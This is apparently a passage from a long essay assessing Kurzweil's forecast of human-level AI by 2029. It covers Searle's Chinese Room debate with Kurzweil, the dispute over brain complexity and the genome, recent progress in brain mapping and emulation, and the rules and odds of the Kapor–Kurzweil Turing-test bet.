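Searle had tried the example on AI researchers, and in his paper he answers their objections. According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does, and it includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored characters as well as the man. Searle replies that the man could memorise everything and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

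Some defenders would say that the man now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle found this absurd because the supposed Chinese system has only rules about which squiggle follows which, and nothing that links the word for hamburgers to actual hamburgers. The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained in a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books that Searle had misunderstood the systems reply, which depends on an ordinary distinction between levels. A glass of water is liquid, for example, even though no single molecule in it is.

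The robot reply adds a camera and limbs, so that the symbols have some connection to the world. Searle responded by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this, and to him they are just more squiggles. Searle also noted that people who give this reply have already conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) also points out this concession, which is a large one for anybody who thinks the mind is a program.

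The brain simulator reply is the closest to Kurzweil's plan of copying the brain's methods. In it, a program reproduces the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the computer with a network of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a junction between two neurons. The man looks up which valves to turn, and the right Chinese answer comes out. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firing but leaves out whatever property of real neurons produces thought.

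### Deep Blue and the pizza

In April 1999 The New York Review of Books published "I Married a Computer", Searle's review of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Searle paid special attention to the chess computer Deep Blue, which Kurzweil had discussed at length. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second and typically looked twelve levels ahead. It scored each final position using a function with about 8,000 factors, then worked back from the scores to choose a move.

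Searle argued that Kasparov was playing chess but Deep Blue was not, and that Kasparov's real opponents were the engineers. In his view, Deep Blue's symbols stood for pieces and moves only because the programmers used them that way, and they could equally have stood for baseball plays or dance steps. He adapted his Chinese Room into a Chess Room, in which a man who has never heard of chess wins by following a rulebook.

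Searle thought that Kurzweil was confusing two meanings of "intelligence". If intelligence means getting better results, a pocket calculator is more intelligent than a mathematician at arithmetic, but it has no intelligence if a mental life is required. This distinction matches the two meanings of "strong AI".

Searle also accused Kurzweil of confusing simulating a process with producing it. A perfect computer simulation of the stomach would not digest a pizza, so Searle saw no reason why a simulation of the brain should be conscious. He had made the same point in 1980 about simulated rainstorms, which leave nobody wet.

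The comparison works only if understanding is like digestion, in that simulating it doesn't produce the real thing. Some activities seem different, since a computer that simulates a pocket calculator gives real answers to real sums. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent: A Real Conversation, Not a Simulated One* (2026) puts talking to a chatbot in this group. Searle would have rejected even the calculator example, because he thought its "4" means four only to the person reading it. So the pizza example illustrates his view but gives little independent support for it.

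### Kurzweil's replies

The New York Review of Books printed a letter from Kurzweil that May, with an answer from Searle. Kurzweil's main argument was a version of the systems reply. He argued that the man is only the central processing unit, the part of a computer that carries out instructions, and that the understanding is spread across the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make while following it. Kurzweil compared the man to a single neuron, writing, "I understand English, but none of my neurons do."

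He also complained that the example hides the size of the task. A program that could answer convincingly would have to be as complex as a brain, and the man would need millions of years to work through it, so the people outside would die before he answered. Kurzweil's own figures imply an even longer time. If the brain does 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second and the man does one, he needs over 600 million years to get through one second of a brain's activity. Searle replied that he had never supposed a man could really do it, and that billions of meaningless steps add up to no more meaning than a few. Still, the size of the task is a reason to be careful about relying on our sense that a man with a rulebook contains no second mind, since nobody has any experience of a process this large.

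Kurzweil replied to Searle's pizza example that an artificial stomach could digest a pizza. He wanted to build "functionally equivalent" re-creations of the brain, which he distinguished from simulations, and he gave implants for deafness and Parkinson's disease as early examples. He accused Searle of believing that nothing can be conscious unless it squirts neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. This misrepresented Searle, whose review had explicitly allowed for an artificial brain with a different chemistry.

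*Are We Spiritual Machines? Ray Kurzweil vs. the Critics of Strong AI* (2002) reprinted the review with a longer response from Kurzweil. Searle had written that a computer just shuffles symbols that are meaningless in themselves. Kurzweil replied that a brain just changes the concentrations of its neurotransmitters and the strengths of its connections, which are also meaningless in themselves. By Searle's reasoning, then, no brain would understand anything. Since people obviously do understand things, Kurzweil concluded that the reasoning must be wrong.

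### Where each side begs the question

Kurzweil assumed what he needed to prove when he called the Chinese room contradictory. He wrote that a competent questioner would quickly expose anything that didn't understand the language. That is true only if good answers require understanding, and Searle denied that they do.

The phrase "functionally equivalent" has the same problem. An artificial stomach digests a pizza because it breaks down the food. Searle pointed out that his pocket calculator is equivalent to him at producing answers but not at producing the conscious thoughts he has while working them out. Kurzweil assumed that copying the brain's processing also copies its understanding, but he would have to show this.

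Searle also assumed the point in dispute, which is whether a whole can understand what its parts don't. He answered Kurzweil's systems reply by saying that if the man in the room can't get from symbols to meanings, neither can the whole computer. Having the man memorise the rules doesn't rescue his argument, because something inside a person can do what the person can't, as when someone's immune system recognises a virus they have never heard of.

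Searle had an answer to Kurzweil's argument about the brain. He took it as established that brains somehow cause understanding, but he never claimed that the pattern of their signals was the reason. He argued only that a program can't cause understanding alone. This is consistent, but it leaves him with very little to say about any particular computer. He admitted in the review that scientists had almost no idea how the brain causes consciousness. If nobody knows which physical properties matter, nobody can be sure that a running computer lacks them. Searle was entitled to say that the right program doesn't guarantee a mind, but he went too far when he wrote that a conscious computer was "out of the question" for neurobiological reasons.

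Neither man said exactly what understanding is. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) criticizes the whole debate for this, since without a definition Searle can always say that whatever the system has isn't real understanding. The paper also considers what the rulebook would need if people outside could ask in Chinese for the sum of any two numbers. A list of answers for numbers of up to ten digits would need 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁰ entries, and would still fail on eleven-digit numbers. So the book has to contain a method for adding, and the man adds without knowing it. This makes it much less obvious that the room has no understanding, although Searle could still say that nobody in it knows that the symbols stand for numbers.

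### Do language models mean what they say?

Searle's argument applies to neural networks as much as to Schank's program. Kurzweil had pointed out that neural networks don't work by following rules about symbols, and Searle replied in his 1999 review that a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a network can. With enough paper and time, the man in the room could do a language model's multiplications and additions by hand. A new method could get around Dreyfus's objection, which was about what rule-following programs would be unable to do, but it would not affect Searle's argument.

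Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* accepts that Searle's "no semantics" was a fair description of AI in 1980, but argues that language models do have semantics because they map words onto representations of their meanings. This does distinguish them from ELIZA, which copied "hate" and "florb" in the same way. But the representations are lists of numbers, and Searle would say that the man in the Chinese room could look them up without learning what any word refers to.

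Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach a conclusion close to Searle's with a different argument. They argue that what a word means on a particular occasion depends partly on what the speaker intends, and that language models don't have the right intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see that it is a cricket bat and would naturally take her to mean that. Most people would still say that her statement is false, so what she meant by "bat" must matter.

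Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against language models starts with how the models handle text. Software cuts the text into short pieces (tokens) and gives each a number. The letters "bat" get the same number whether they refer to an animal or sports equipment. The network could just as well process proteins or brain scans, and it has no information about whether its numbers stand for those or for text. Because it is trained to predict tokens, they think any beliefs it has are about which tokens tend to occur together.

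The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step. A transformer then repeatedly mixes the numbers for each word with those for the words around it, so "bat" in a sentence about caves ends up with different numbers from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. The two senses are therefore distinct inside the model, although this doesn't prove that it intends anything. The signals in a brain also lack labels identifying them as being about sounds or sights, so Kurzweil's argument again counts against the point about proteins.

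Other philosophers think that language models can borrow meaning from people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in which Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The proof was Gödel's. When Lucy repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, because she picked up the name from people who use it for him. Language models also pick up their words from people who used them meaningfully. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name takes an intention to use it as others do, so somebody who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor.

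Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further than Mandelkern and Linzen. In a passage quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), they call ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with beliefs and desires.

The recent argument closest to Searle's is about consciousness. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that computation depends on someone who already has experiences, so it can't be what creates experience. On his account, a voltage counts as a 1 or a 0 only because such an observer has decided to divide up the voltages that way. Searle had said in 1999 that computation is in the eye of the beholder. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, though PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes that he was not speaking for the company. Like Searle, he allows that an artificial system could be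 conscious because of what it is physically made of, so he faces the same difficulty of showing that the chips running today's models are made of the wrong thing.

### What follows for 2029

Searle's argument gives no reason to expect human-level AI later than Kurzweil does. None of its premises concerns speed, cost or dates, and in the review he granted, for the sake of argument, all of Kurzweil's predictions about what computers would be able to do. His argument is about whether running a program amounts to understanding, so whether a machine fulfills the forecast by the end of 2029 would neither refute nor support it.

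Because Searle's argument is about whether a machine understands what it does, no one can refute it by building a more capable machine. The argument is also irrelevant to most of the practical consequences of AI. For example, a vaccine designed by a machine could work even if the machine didn't understand what a virus is.

The argument matters much more for Kurzweil's prediction that people will copy their minds into computers and live on as software. If Searle is right, the copy might talk exactly like the original person but have no experiences. Kurzweil can't offer a test that would settle this, since he agrees that objective measurement can't detect subjective experience. He predicted in the 1999 book that machines would say they were conscious and that people would believe them. Searle replied that he could already program his own computer to print "I am conscious".

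Searle thought that anyone who wanted to build a conscious machine would first have to find out how the brain causes consciousness, then make something else that does the same, much as engineers made an artificial heart after learning what a heart does. He thought that brain science was still at an early stage and that Moore's law would not speed it up.

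## Whether the brain must be understood first

Searle thought that engineers would have to learn how the brain causes consciousness before they could build a conscious machine. Kurzweil, Allen and Greaves were concerned with ability rather than consciousness, but they also expected the software for human-level AI to depend on knowledge of the brain. They disagreed mainly about how fast that knowledge would grow. Kurzweil allowed for other routes, but in his 2001 essay on accelerating returns he called copying the brain's design "the most compelling scenario".

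### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves argued that Kurzweil's timetable required a "massive acceleration" in the understanding of "every facet of the human brain". They thought progress was more likely to slow down, because as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they usually need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the complexity brake. They added that major insights sometimes force researchers to reconsider what they thought was settled. One of their examples, which AI Impacts lists, was the discovery of long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons after heavy use.

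Allen and Greaves expected the brake to affect brain science because neurons vary so much. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that researchers keep finding more variation as they examine the brain more closely. A memory chip consists of billions of identical parts, so understanding one is enough to understand them all. Allen and Greaves thought evolution and the environment had refined each of the brain's circuits individually, in which case a researcher who works out one circuit learns little about the next.

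The neurologist Steven Novella had described a similar effect a year earlier in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*. He suggested that in some fields each further 1% of improvement might be ten times as hard as the one before. If so, researchers whose tools double in power every year would make only linear progress. They would gain 1% about every 3.3 years, because that is how long their tools take to become ten times as powerful.

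Novella contrasted this with the human genome, where he thought the last 10% was no harder to sequence than the first. But the sequence that scientists declared finished in 2003 left out about 8% of the genome, mostly very repetitive stretches, and they did not complete it until 2022. So even Kurzweil's favourite example of exponential progress slowed down near the end. Later progress also weakened Novella's own example, speech recognition. It seemed to have reached diminishing returns by 2010, but another method, neural networks, made it much more accurate within a few years.

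### A pancreas and a genome

Kurzweil (2011), replying to Allen in *Kurzweil responds*, argued that engineers can copy what an organ does without modelling every cell in it. An artificial pancreas, for example, has to release the right amount of insulin for the level of sugar in the blood, but it doesn't have to reproduce the details of individual pancreatic cells. Similarly, he thought a program could replace a cluster of neurons if it turned the same inputs into the same outputs. He reported that efficient models of this kind needed about a thousandth of the computation that the neurons were theoretically capable of.

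The pancreas is an unusually easy case because physiologists already know what it is supposed to do, while nobody can describe the job of most brain regions that precisely. Kevin Shapiro, who studied the neuroscience of higher mental functions, raised this problem after reviewing Kurzweil's 2005 book for the magazine Commentary. Kurzweil responded to the review with a letter that pointed to a successful simulation of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Shapiro answered that scientists had known the cerebellum's simple, repeating wiring for a hundred years but mostly didn't know what its inputs and outputs contribute to thought. He added that twice as much data about how the brain looks does not mean twice as much understanding of how it works.

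Kurzweil's other reply to Allen and Greaves was that the brain can't have a separate design for every circuit, because the genome is too small to hold one. The human genome has about 3.2 billion bases, and each base is one of four chemical letters, which takes 2 bits to record:

3.2 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.4 × 10⁹ bits = 800 million bytes.

Much of the genome is repetitive. One sequence, called Alu, occurs hundreds of thousands of times, so the genome can be compressed into a much smaller file. In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the compressed size at about 100 million bytes in one essay and 23 million in another. His estimate in Kurzweil (2006), *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, was 30 to 100 million.

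The range makes little difference to the argument. On Kurzweil's figures, the brain has 100 trillion connections. Recording which of its 100 billion neurons a connection leads to takes about 37 bits (log₂ 10¹¹), so a full list would take up roughly 460 trillion bytes. That is more than half a million times the size of the uncompressed genome and 5 to 20 million times that of the compressed one.

So the genome cannot contain a wiring list. Kurzweil concluded that it specifies processes that lay down connections with a good deal of randomness, after which the connections organise themselves. He was correct, and this rules out the idea that evolution designed every circuit separately. But Allen and Greaves had attributed the circuits to the environment as well as evolution. Kurzweil himself wrote in 2001 that the brain's complexity grows more than ten-millionfold as a person interacts with the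 world, so a small genome is compatible with a brain in which no two circuits are alike.

### The million lines of code

Kurzweil had already got into a public argument over the genome in August 2010, after a talk at the Singularity Summit conference. Reporters wrote that he expected to reverse-engineer the brain within a decade. They also repeated his calculation that the compressed genome is about 50 million bytes, that about half of it concerns the brain, and that those 25 million bytes are equivalent to a million lines of code.

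PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, argued in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the premise that the genome contains the brain's design is "utterly false". He described the genome as data rather than a program. It contains a set of molecular tools and some rules about when cells should use them. The brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings, and he said biologists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions.

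Myers illustrated this with RHEB, a small protein that is active in the brain and helps to control how cells grow. Biologists could not tell what it did from its sequence of 184 amino acids, the units that make up proteins, so they had to interfere with one protein at a time and measure what happened to the others. Myers unfairly mocked Kurzweil for supposedly reducing RHEB to 12 bytes of code. Specifying 184 amino acids of twenty possible kinds takes about 100 bytes, and compression shrinks the genome mostly by removing repeated stretches, not by shrinking individual genes. But biologists still can't work out what the protein does in a living cell from those 100 bytes alone.

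Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades, not one, and that he meant understanding the brain's basic principles of operation. He said he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome, and had brought up the genome to answer people who thought a simulated brain would need trillions of lines of code. He claimed only that the genome limits how much information a brain can contain before the outside world starts to affect it.

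This did not satisfy Myers. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, he compared the argument to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that operating systems, computer games and Microsoft Word must contain very little information. A perfect copy of the processor would not include the games. He also objected that Kurzweil had never estimated how much scientists already knew about the brain or how much they still had to learn. Without a starting point, calling the growth of knowledge exponential does not produce a date. Myers pointed out that a penny in the bank also grows exponentially but won't be a million dollars in twenty years.

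Novella thought Myers had been too harsh but was closer to the truth than Kurzweil. He objected that a brain interacts with its environment from the start of its development. The visual cortex needs visual input to develop properly, and the language areas need exposure to language. He agreed with Kurzweil that the cortex contains similar modules repeated many times, but said each copy has its own meaningful pattern of connections to the rest of the brain and the body. He also noted that "basic" principles were vague enough for Kurzweil to claim success at any time.

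Kurzweil was right that a short genetic description limits the information needed to start growing a brain, provided that a cell and an environment are there to read it. It doesn't limit how much the environment adds, or how hard it is to discover how the resulting brain works. The rules of Go fit on one page, and people have been studying their consequences for more than two thousand years. The limit also doesn't make the right program easy to find, since there are 2^200,000,000 different files of 25 million bytes.

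Myers's analogy also has a weakness, because programmers have to write a computer game, while a child learns about the world from experience. A machine with learning rules as good as the brain's could learn about the world in the same way. Kurzweil's argument gives some reason to hope that such rules are short.

At the end of his first post, Myers correctly predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to take an unknown protein sequence and work out everything the protein does. He also mentioned an easier problem that was still unsolved, predicting the shape into which a protein folds. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a neural network, predicted the shapes of most proteins in an international test about as accurately as laboratory experiments. It had learned from shapes that biologists had already measured, and its makers did not first have to find out how a chain of amino acids folds.

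### Copying without understanding

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, thought the debate about understanding was unnecessary. If scanners can record a brain in enough detail, a computer can run the resulting model even if nobody knows why it works. The logic is valid, and evolution produced intelligent brains without any understanding of how they work.

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that the difficulty is in the scanning. It has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Yet Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, wrote in late 2025 that nobody had a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

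According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), researchers can't yet work out how a brain functions from its structure alone. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect to which, but mostly not how strong a connection is or how a neuron will respond to the signals it receives. For that, researchers need recordings of the living brain, ideally from the same animal. They have to make the recordings before mapping, which involves cutting the dead brain into slices tens of nanometres thick.

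Cannon expected scanners to capture the brain's activity as well, and mentioned functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects activity in a living person from outside the skull. But fMRI is far too coarse to distinguish the signals of individual neurons. Allen and Greaves were therefore right that a scan needs to come with knowledge of how the parts behave, though this is much less than a theory of how the whole brain thinks.

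### Brain mapping since 2001

In 2001 Kurzweil expected detailed models of several hundred brain regions by about 2031, and complete maps of the human brain's neurons and connections by the 2020s. In 2006 he expected the models sooner, within about twenty years.

Scientists have made great progress since then, but mostly on very small brains. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presented the first complete connectome, or wiring map, of an adult fruit fly's brain. In April 2025, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues) described a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. The researchers showed videos to a mouse and recorded how more than 70,000 of its neurons responded. According to *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, they then sliced and imaged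 the same tissue and reconstructed about 60,000 excitatory neurons, the main kind, and 500 million synapses, the junctions between neurons.

The table compares these maps with the size of the whole task. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives the neuron counts for the worm, the mouse and the human. The mouse's synapse count is that report's figure for a cubic millimetre multiplied by the volume of the mouse's brain, and the human count is Kurzweil's.

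| | Neurons | Synapses | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Under 10,000 | Complete (1986) |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | 54.5 million | Complete brain (2024) |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 200 billion | One cubic millimetre of about 440 (2025) |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 100 trillion | Small samples |

The fly map is also evidence in the dispute over whether every circuit is unique. Its neurons fall into more than 8,400 types, with about 17 neurons per type on average. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares it with a partial map of another fly. The number of cells of each type and the strong connections were largely the same in both, but the weights of the connections varied a surprising amount. The variation was greater in the mushroom body, where the most common type of cell was almost twice as numerous in one map as in the other.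 That makes sense, because flies need the mushroom body for learning and memory. So at least in flies, much more of the brain's design is standard than Allen and Greaves suggested, but a brain with thousands of neuron types is far from one simple module repeated everywhere.

The largest detailed simulation is newer. Dueweke (2025) reports for the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, that a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. This is a major technical achievement, but it isn't a copy of any particular mouse's cortex. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex at the level of synapses, so the team must have filled in most of the connections from more general data.

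Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which produces the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. They imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style very well, but if someone asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would remember the event or report that it couldn't. Kurzweil wanted to copy only the brain's methods, which requires less than emulation, but researchers still have to find out what those methods are.

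Progress has also been much slower than the yearly doubling that Kurzweil assumed for brain scanning. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data researchers can record from neurons, mostly in animals, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. That is a doubling every two and a half years, whereas yearly doubling would have produced growth of about 130,000-fold. The cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the worm to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, halving roughly every five years.

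Mapping large brains is far too expensive even at $100 per neuron. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, for mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the computer's tracing errors would cost another $7–21 billion. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows a trend towards $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a human brain would cost about $86 billion, but reaching it would require costs to fall much faster than they have in the past.

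The complexity brake is only part of the explanation for this. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so the field might move faster with more money. But they also report that nobody knows which biological details a faithful model needs, and that no method has yet recorded the individual signals of more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once in any species. Kurzweil's prediction of detailed models of several hundred human brain regions by 2031 will almost certainly fail.

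### How language models were built instead

Kurzweil and Shapiro argued over an early example of what later happened in AI. Kurzweil praised a Google program that translated between Arabic and English. It had learned from large collections of texts in both languages, and nobody on the team spoke Arabic. Shapiro was unimpressed because the program had no way to represent rules of grammar and scored about 0.52 on a scale where 1 meant equivalent to a human translation. He thought any five-year-old could learn a language better from a few months in a playground, and that language could not be "reduced to simple pattern recognition".

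Shapiro described the program of the time accurately, but its successors became fluent without anyone giving them rules of grammar. In 2017 another team at Google introduced the transformer to improve translation. OpenAI and other companies then trained much larger transformers to predict the next word in general text. They trained the models further on examples of good answers, and rewarded answers that people preferred or that passed an automatic check. None of these steps required a theory of how people understand a sentence. To choose between two designs, developers could train both and keep the one that made better predictions.

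The software that trains a language model can be very short. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, published a program of about 600 lines that can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The program needs large libraries of existing code to run, much as a genome works only inside a cell. That version of GPT-2 has 124 million weights, and nearly all the information in them comes from the text it was trained on. Kurzweil's genome argument, that a small program can grow into something far more complicated by interacting with the world, therefore describes language models very well.

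Myers's objection also applies to language models, because nobody can learn how the trained network answers a question by reading those 600 lines. Researchers can inspect every weight, record every artificial neuron and change any of them. Brain scientists would love to have data like that, but AI researchers can still explain only some of what these models do. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording found the same problem with something much simpler, the processor of an early home computer. They had a complete map of its 3,510 transistors and analysed it with the standard methods of neuroscience, including disabling transistors one at a time to see which video games would still start. The methods revealed many patterns but didn't produce a useful account of how the chip processes information. Kurzweil's plan depended on more data automatically bringing understanding, and Shapiro was right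 that it doesn't.

Language models show that Allen and Greaves were wrong to draw conclusions about AI from brain science. The complexity brake may well slow neuroscience, but it slows AI only if AI has to wait for neuroscience. They could still answer that no system yet matches people at everything, and that the remaining abilities will need a deep theory of cognition. That may be true, but in 2011 they used the lack of such a theory to explain why programs had no general knowledge of the world, and developers have since given programs that knowledge without one.

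Kurzweil was closer to right on this question, though not for the reasons he emphasised. He had left room for other routes, and in 2006 he admitted that reverse-engineering the brain had hardly contributed to AI until very recently. He called it "an existence proof" that the software would arrive within a couple of decades. In his 2001 essay, he predicted that neural networks, combined with other techniques, would learn to understand language by the 2010s, and that people could then have computers read "all of the world's literature". This was an excellent forecast and close to today's method, but he gave it one paragraph before discussing brain scanning at length.

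But Kurzweil's original date for the software came from the expected progress of brain models, which are far behind schedule. If human-level AI does arrive by 2029, he will have been right about the date but largely wrong about the method. His estimate of the brain's computing power was a reasonable guide to the hardware needed for a machine that used the brain's methods, but a machine that used different methods could need much more or much less.

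### The debt to neuroscience

AI took some important ideas from the study of the brain. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described the artificial neuron, a simplified mathematical version of a real one. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles, and that others respond to more complicated combinations. In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima modelled a layered pattern-recognition network on these findings. His design led to convolutional networks, which were behind much of the progress in image recognition in the 2010s. Antikythera's *Learning* describes how such a network, as it learns from labelled pictures, builds complex features out of simpler ones without being told which features to use.

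These ideas are very general, and the people who borrowed them did not need a wiring map or a detailed model of a brain region. Later inventions draw even less on biology. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, and neuroscientists have not agreed on whether the brain does anything like it. Engineers developed the transformer to make machine translation better and faster.

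Much of the help now goes from AI to neuroscience. Neural networks trace the neurons in microscope images, which is one of the main reasons brain mapping has become so much cheaper. They can also predict how a mouse's neurons will respond to kinds of pictures that were not in the training data. Kurzweil expected models of the brain to lead to human-level AI, but it may well arrive first and help neuroscientists build the models.

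## The Kapor–Kurzweil bet and what a Turing test shows

Kurzweil's chosen test of whether a machine has reached the human level is the Turing test. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, predicted that by 2029 no computer "will have passed the Turing Test", and Kurzweil bet against him. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the wager. If Kapor wins, the $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group he helped to found; if he loses, it will go to the Kurzweil Foundation.

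### Kapor's argument

Kapor began with the breadth of the test, in which a judge can ask about anything in human experience, including art, science, personal history and relationships, and can connect these subjects with analogies and metaphors. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admissions test, or winning *Jeopardy!*, because both rely on remembering facts. IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* nine years later, which is consistent with his argument. Kapor thought it much less likely that a machine could "weave things together in new ways" or match the full range of human imagination. He believed that computers seem smarter in theory to people who underestimate human beings.

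Kapor then argued that a computer could not have human experiences because it has no body, sense organs, feelings or awareness. In his view, people's bodies shape everything about their lives. People are in constant contact with their surroundings, and perceiving and acting matter as much to experience as thinking does. He held that emotion is at least as basic as thought and limits what a person can think. People are also conscious and can reflect on themselves. Without human experiences, he concluded, a computer "cannot fool a smart judge bent on exposing it".

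Kapor's most original argument was about how a machine would get its knowledge. Kurzweil expected it to read scanned books and other texts. Kapor replied that people learn mainly from experience, and that book learning only adds to this. Much of what they know about bodies, perception and feelings is tacit knowledge, which they can use but cannot fully put into words. Since nobody has written it down, a machine could not learn it from any amount of reading. The machine would be a kind of idiot savant, and a judge would recognise it by the gaps in its knowledge.

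Kapor also doubted that copying the brain's information processing would be enough. Hormones regulate emotion, which affects thought, and scientists knew very little about how the brain and the hormone system interact. Earlier generations had compared the brain to a telephone switchboard, and he expected the comparison with a computer to become outdated too.

### Kurzweil's answers

Kurzweil agreed with Kapor that a machine would need a body, but thought that the body could be virtual and would be easier to simulate than a brain. He also agreed that emotion was central. He considered responding appropriately to other people's feelings the most complex thing human beings do, and so the main thing to learn from the brain. He thought hormones added little to the difficulty because they carry far less information than neurons.

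On consciousness, he pointed out that the Turing test measures performance. A machine would need a model of itself to talk about its own thoughts, but it could have one whether or not it had experiences. On imagination, he argued more generally that the size and complexity of the nervous system were enough to explain the subtlety of human behaviour, and that engineers would be able to reproduce both.

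Kurzweil said Kapor's most compelling argument was the one about experience. He replied that machines would also learn from experience, by dealing with people directly and observing huge amounts of human interaction over the web.

A simpler answer to the tacit-knowledge argument is that the judge sees only text. Tacit knowledge can help the judge identify the machine only if it affects what people type. In that case it leaves traces in the billions of pages they have typed, and a machine may be able to learn it from those traces. For example, people can't fully explain how they know that a friend is upset, but they have written many conversations in which somebody notices.

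This doesn't completely refute the argument, because a judge can ask something that nobody has written about. Suppose the judge asks whether it is possible to say "k" with the tip of the tongue pressed against the upper teeth. A person can find out in a second by trying it, but a machine has to work out from what it has read about speech that "k" uses the back of the tongue. A smart judge could make up hundreds of questions like this, and the machine would have to get nearly all of them right, or get them wrong in the way a person would.

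Kapor also set the standard too high by asking the machine to match "everything people can do". The machine in the bet competes with three particular people, who may not be very imaginative.

### The rules

Kurzweil and Kapor spent months negotiating the rules, which Kurzweil published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each have a seat or choose someone to fill it, and together they choose a third member with a middle position. If they can't agree on one, the foundation decides. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. One trial then works as follows:

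1. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours each. That is eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all.
2. All four candidates try to seem as human as possible. They may lie about their histories or anything else.
3. Each judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine. The computer has to fool at least two of the three judges.
4. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank has to equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

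The computer must meet both conditions. This invented example shows how the ranking works:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The computer ties with foil B and beats foil C, so it meets the ranking condition even though foil A did better.

A session has at least three trials, or 72 hours of interviews. Kurzweil, another committee member or the foundation can call a session at any time, but a committee member who calls one before the final session in 2029 has to find the money for it. The foundation doesn't have to hold more than two sessions before then. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029.

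The definitions are strict too. A computer may not contain biological neurons, although it may simulate them. A human must be someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, inside or outside the head. This rule presumably stops a judge from asking an AI system for help. Read literally, it might also disqualify anyone who depends on a chatbot at work, though it would have excluded hardly anyone in 2002.

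With so few judges, luck matters a lot. If a machine imitates people so perfectly that the judges can only rank the candidates at random, it will meet the ranking condition 9 times out of 16, or 56% of the time. The figure is above half because ties count in the machine's favour. If each judge identifies only the lowest-ranked candidate as the machine, a machine that meets this condition also meets the other, because a computer that two judges put last has a lower median rank than every foil.

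Kurzweil and Kapor didn't specify how many of the three trials the computer has to pass. The perfect imitator would have about a 92% chance of passing if one were enough, 59% if it needed two, and 18% if it needed all three. The committee will have to settle this, and its choice could determine who wins the bet.

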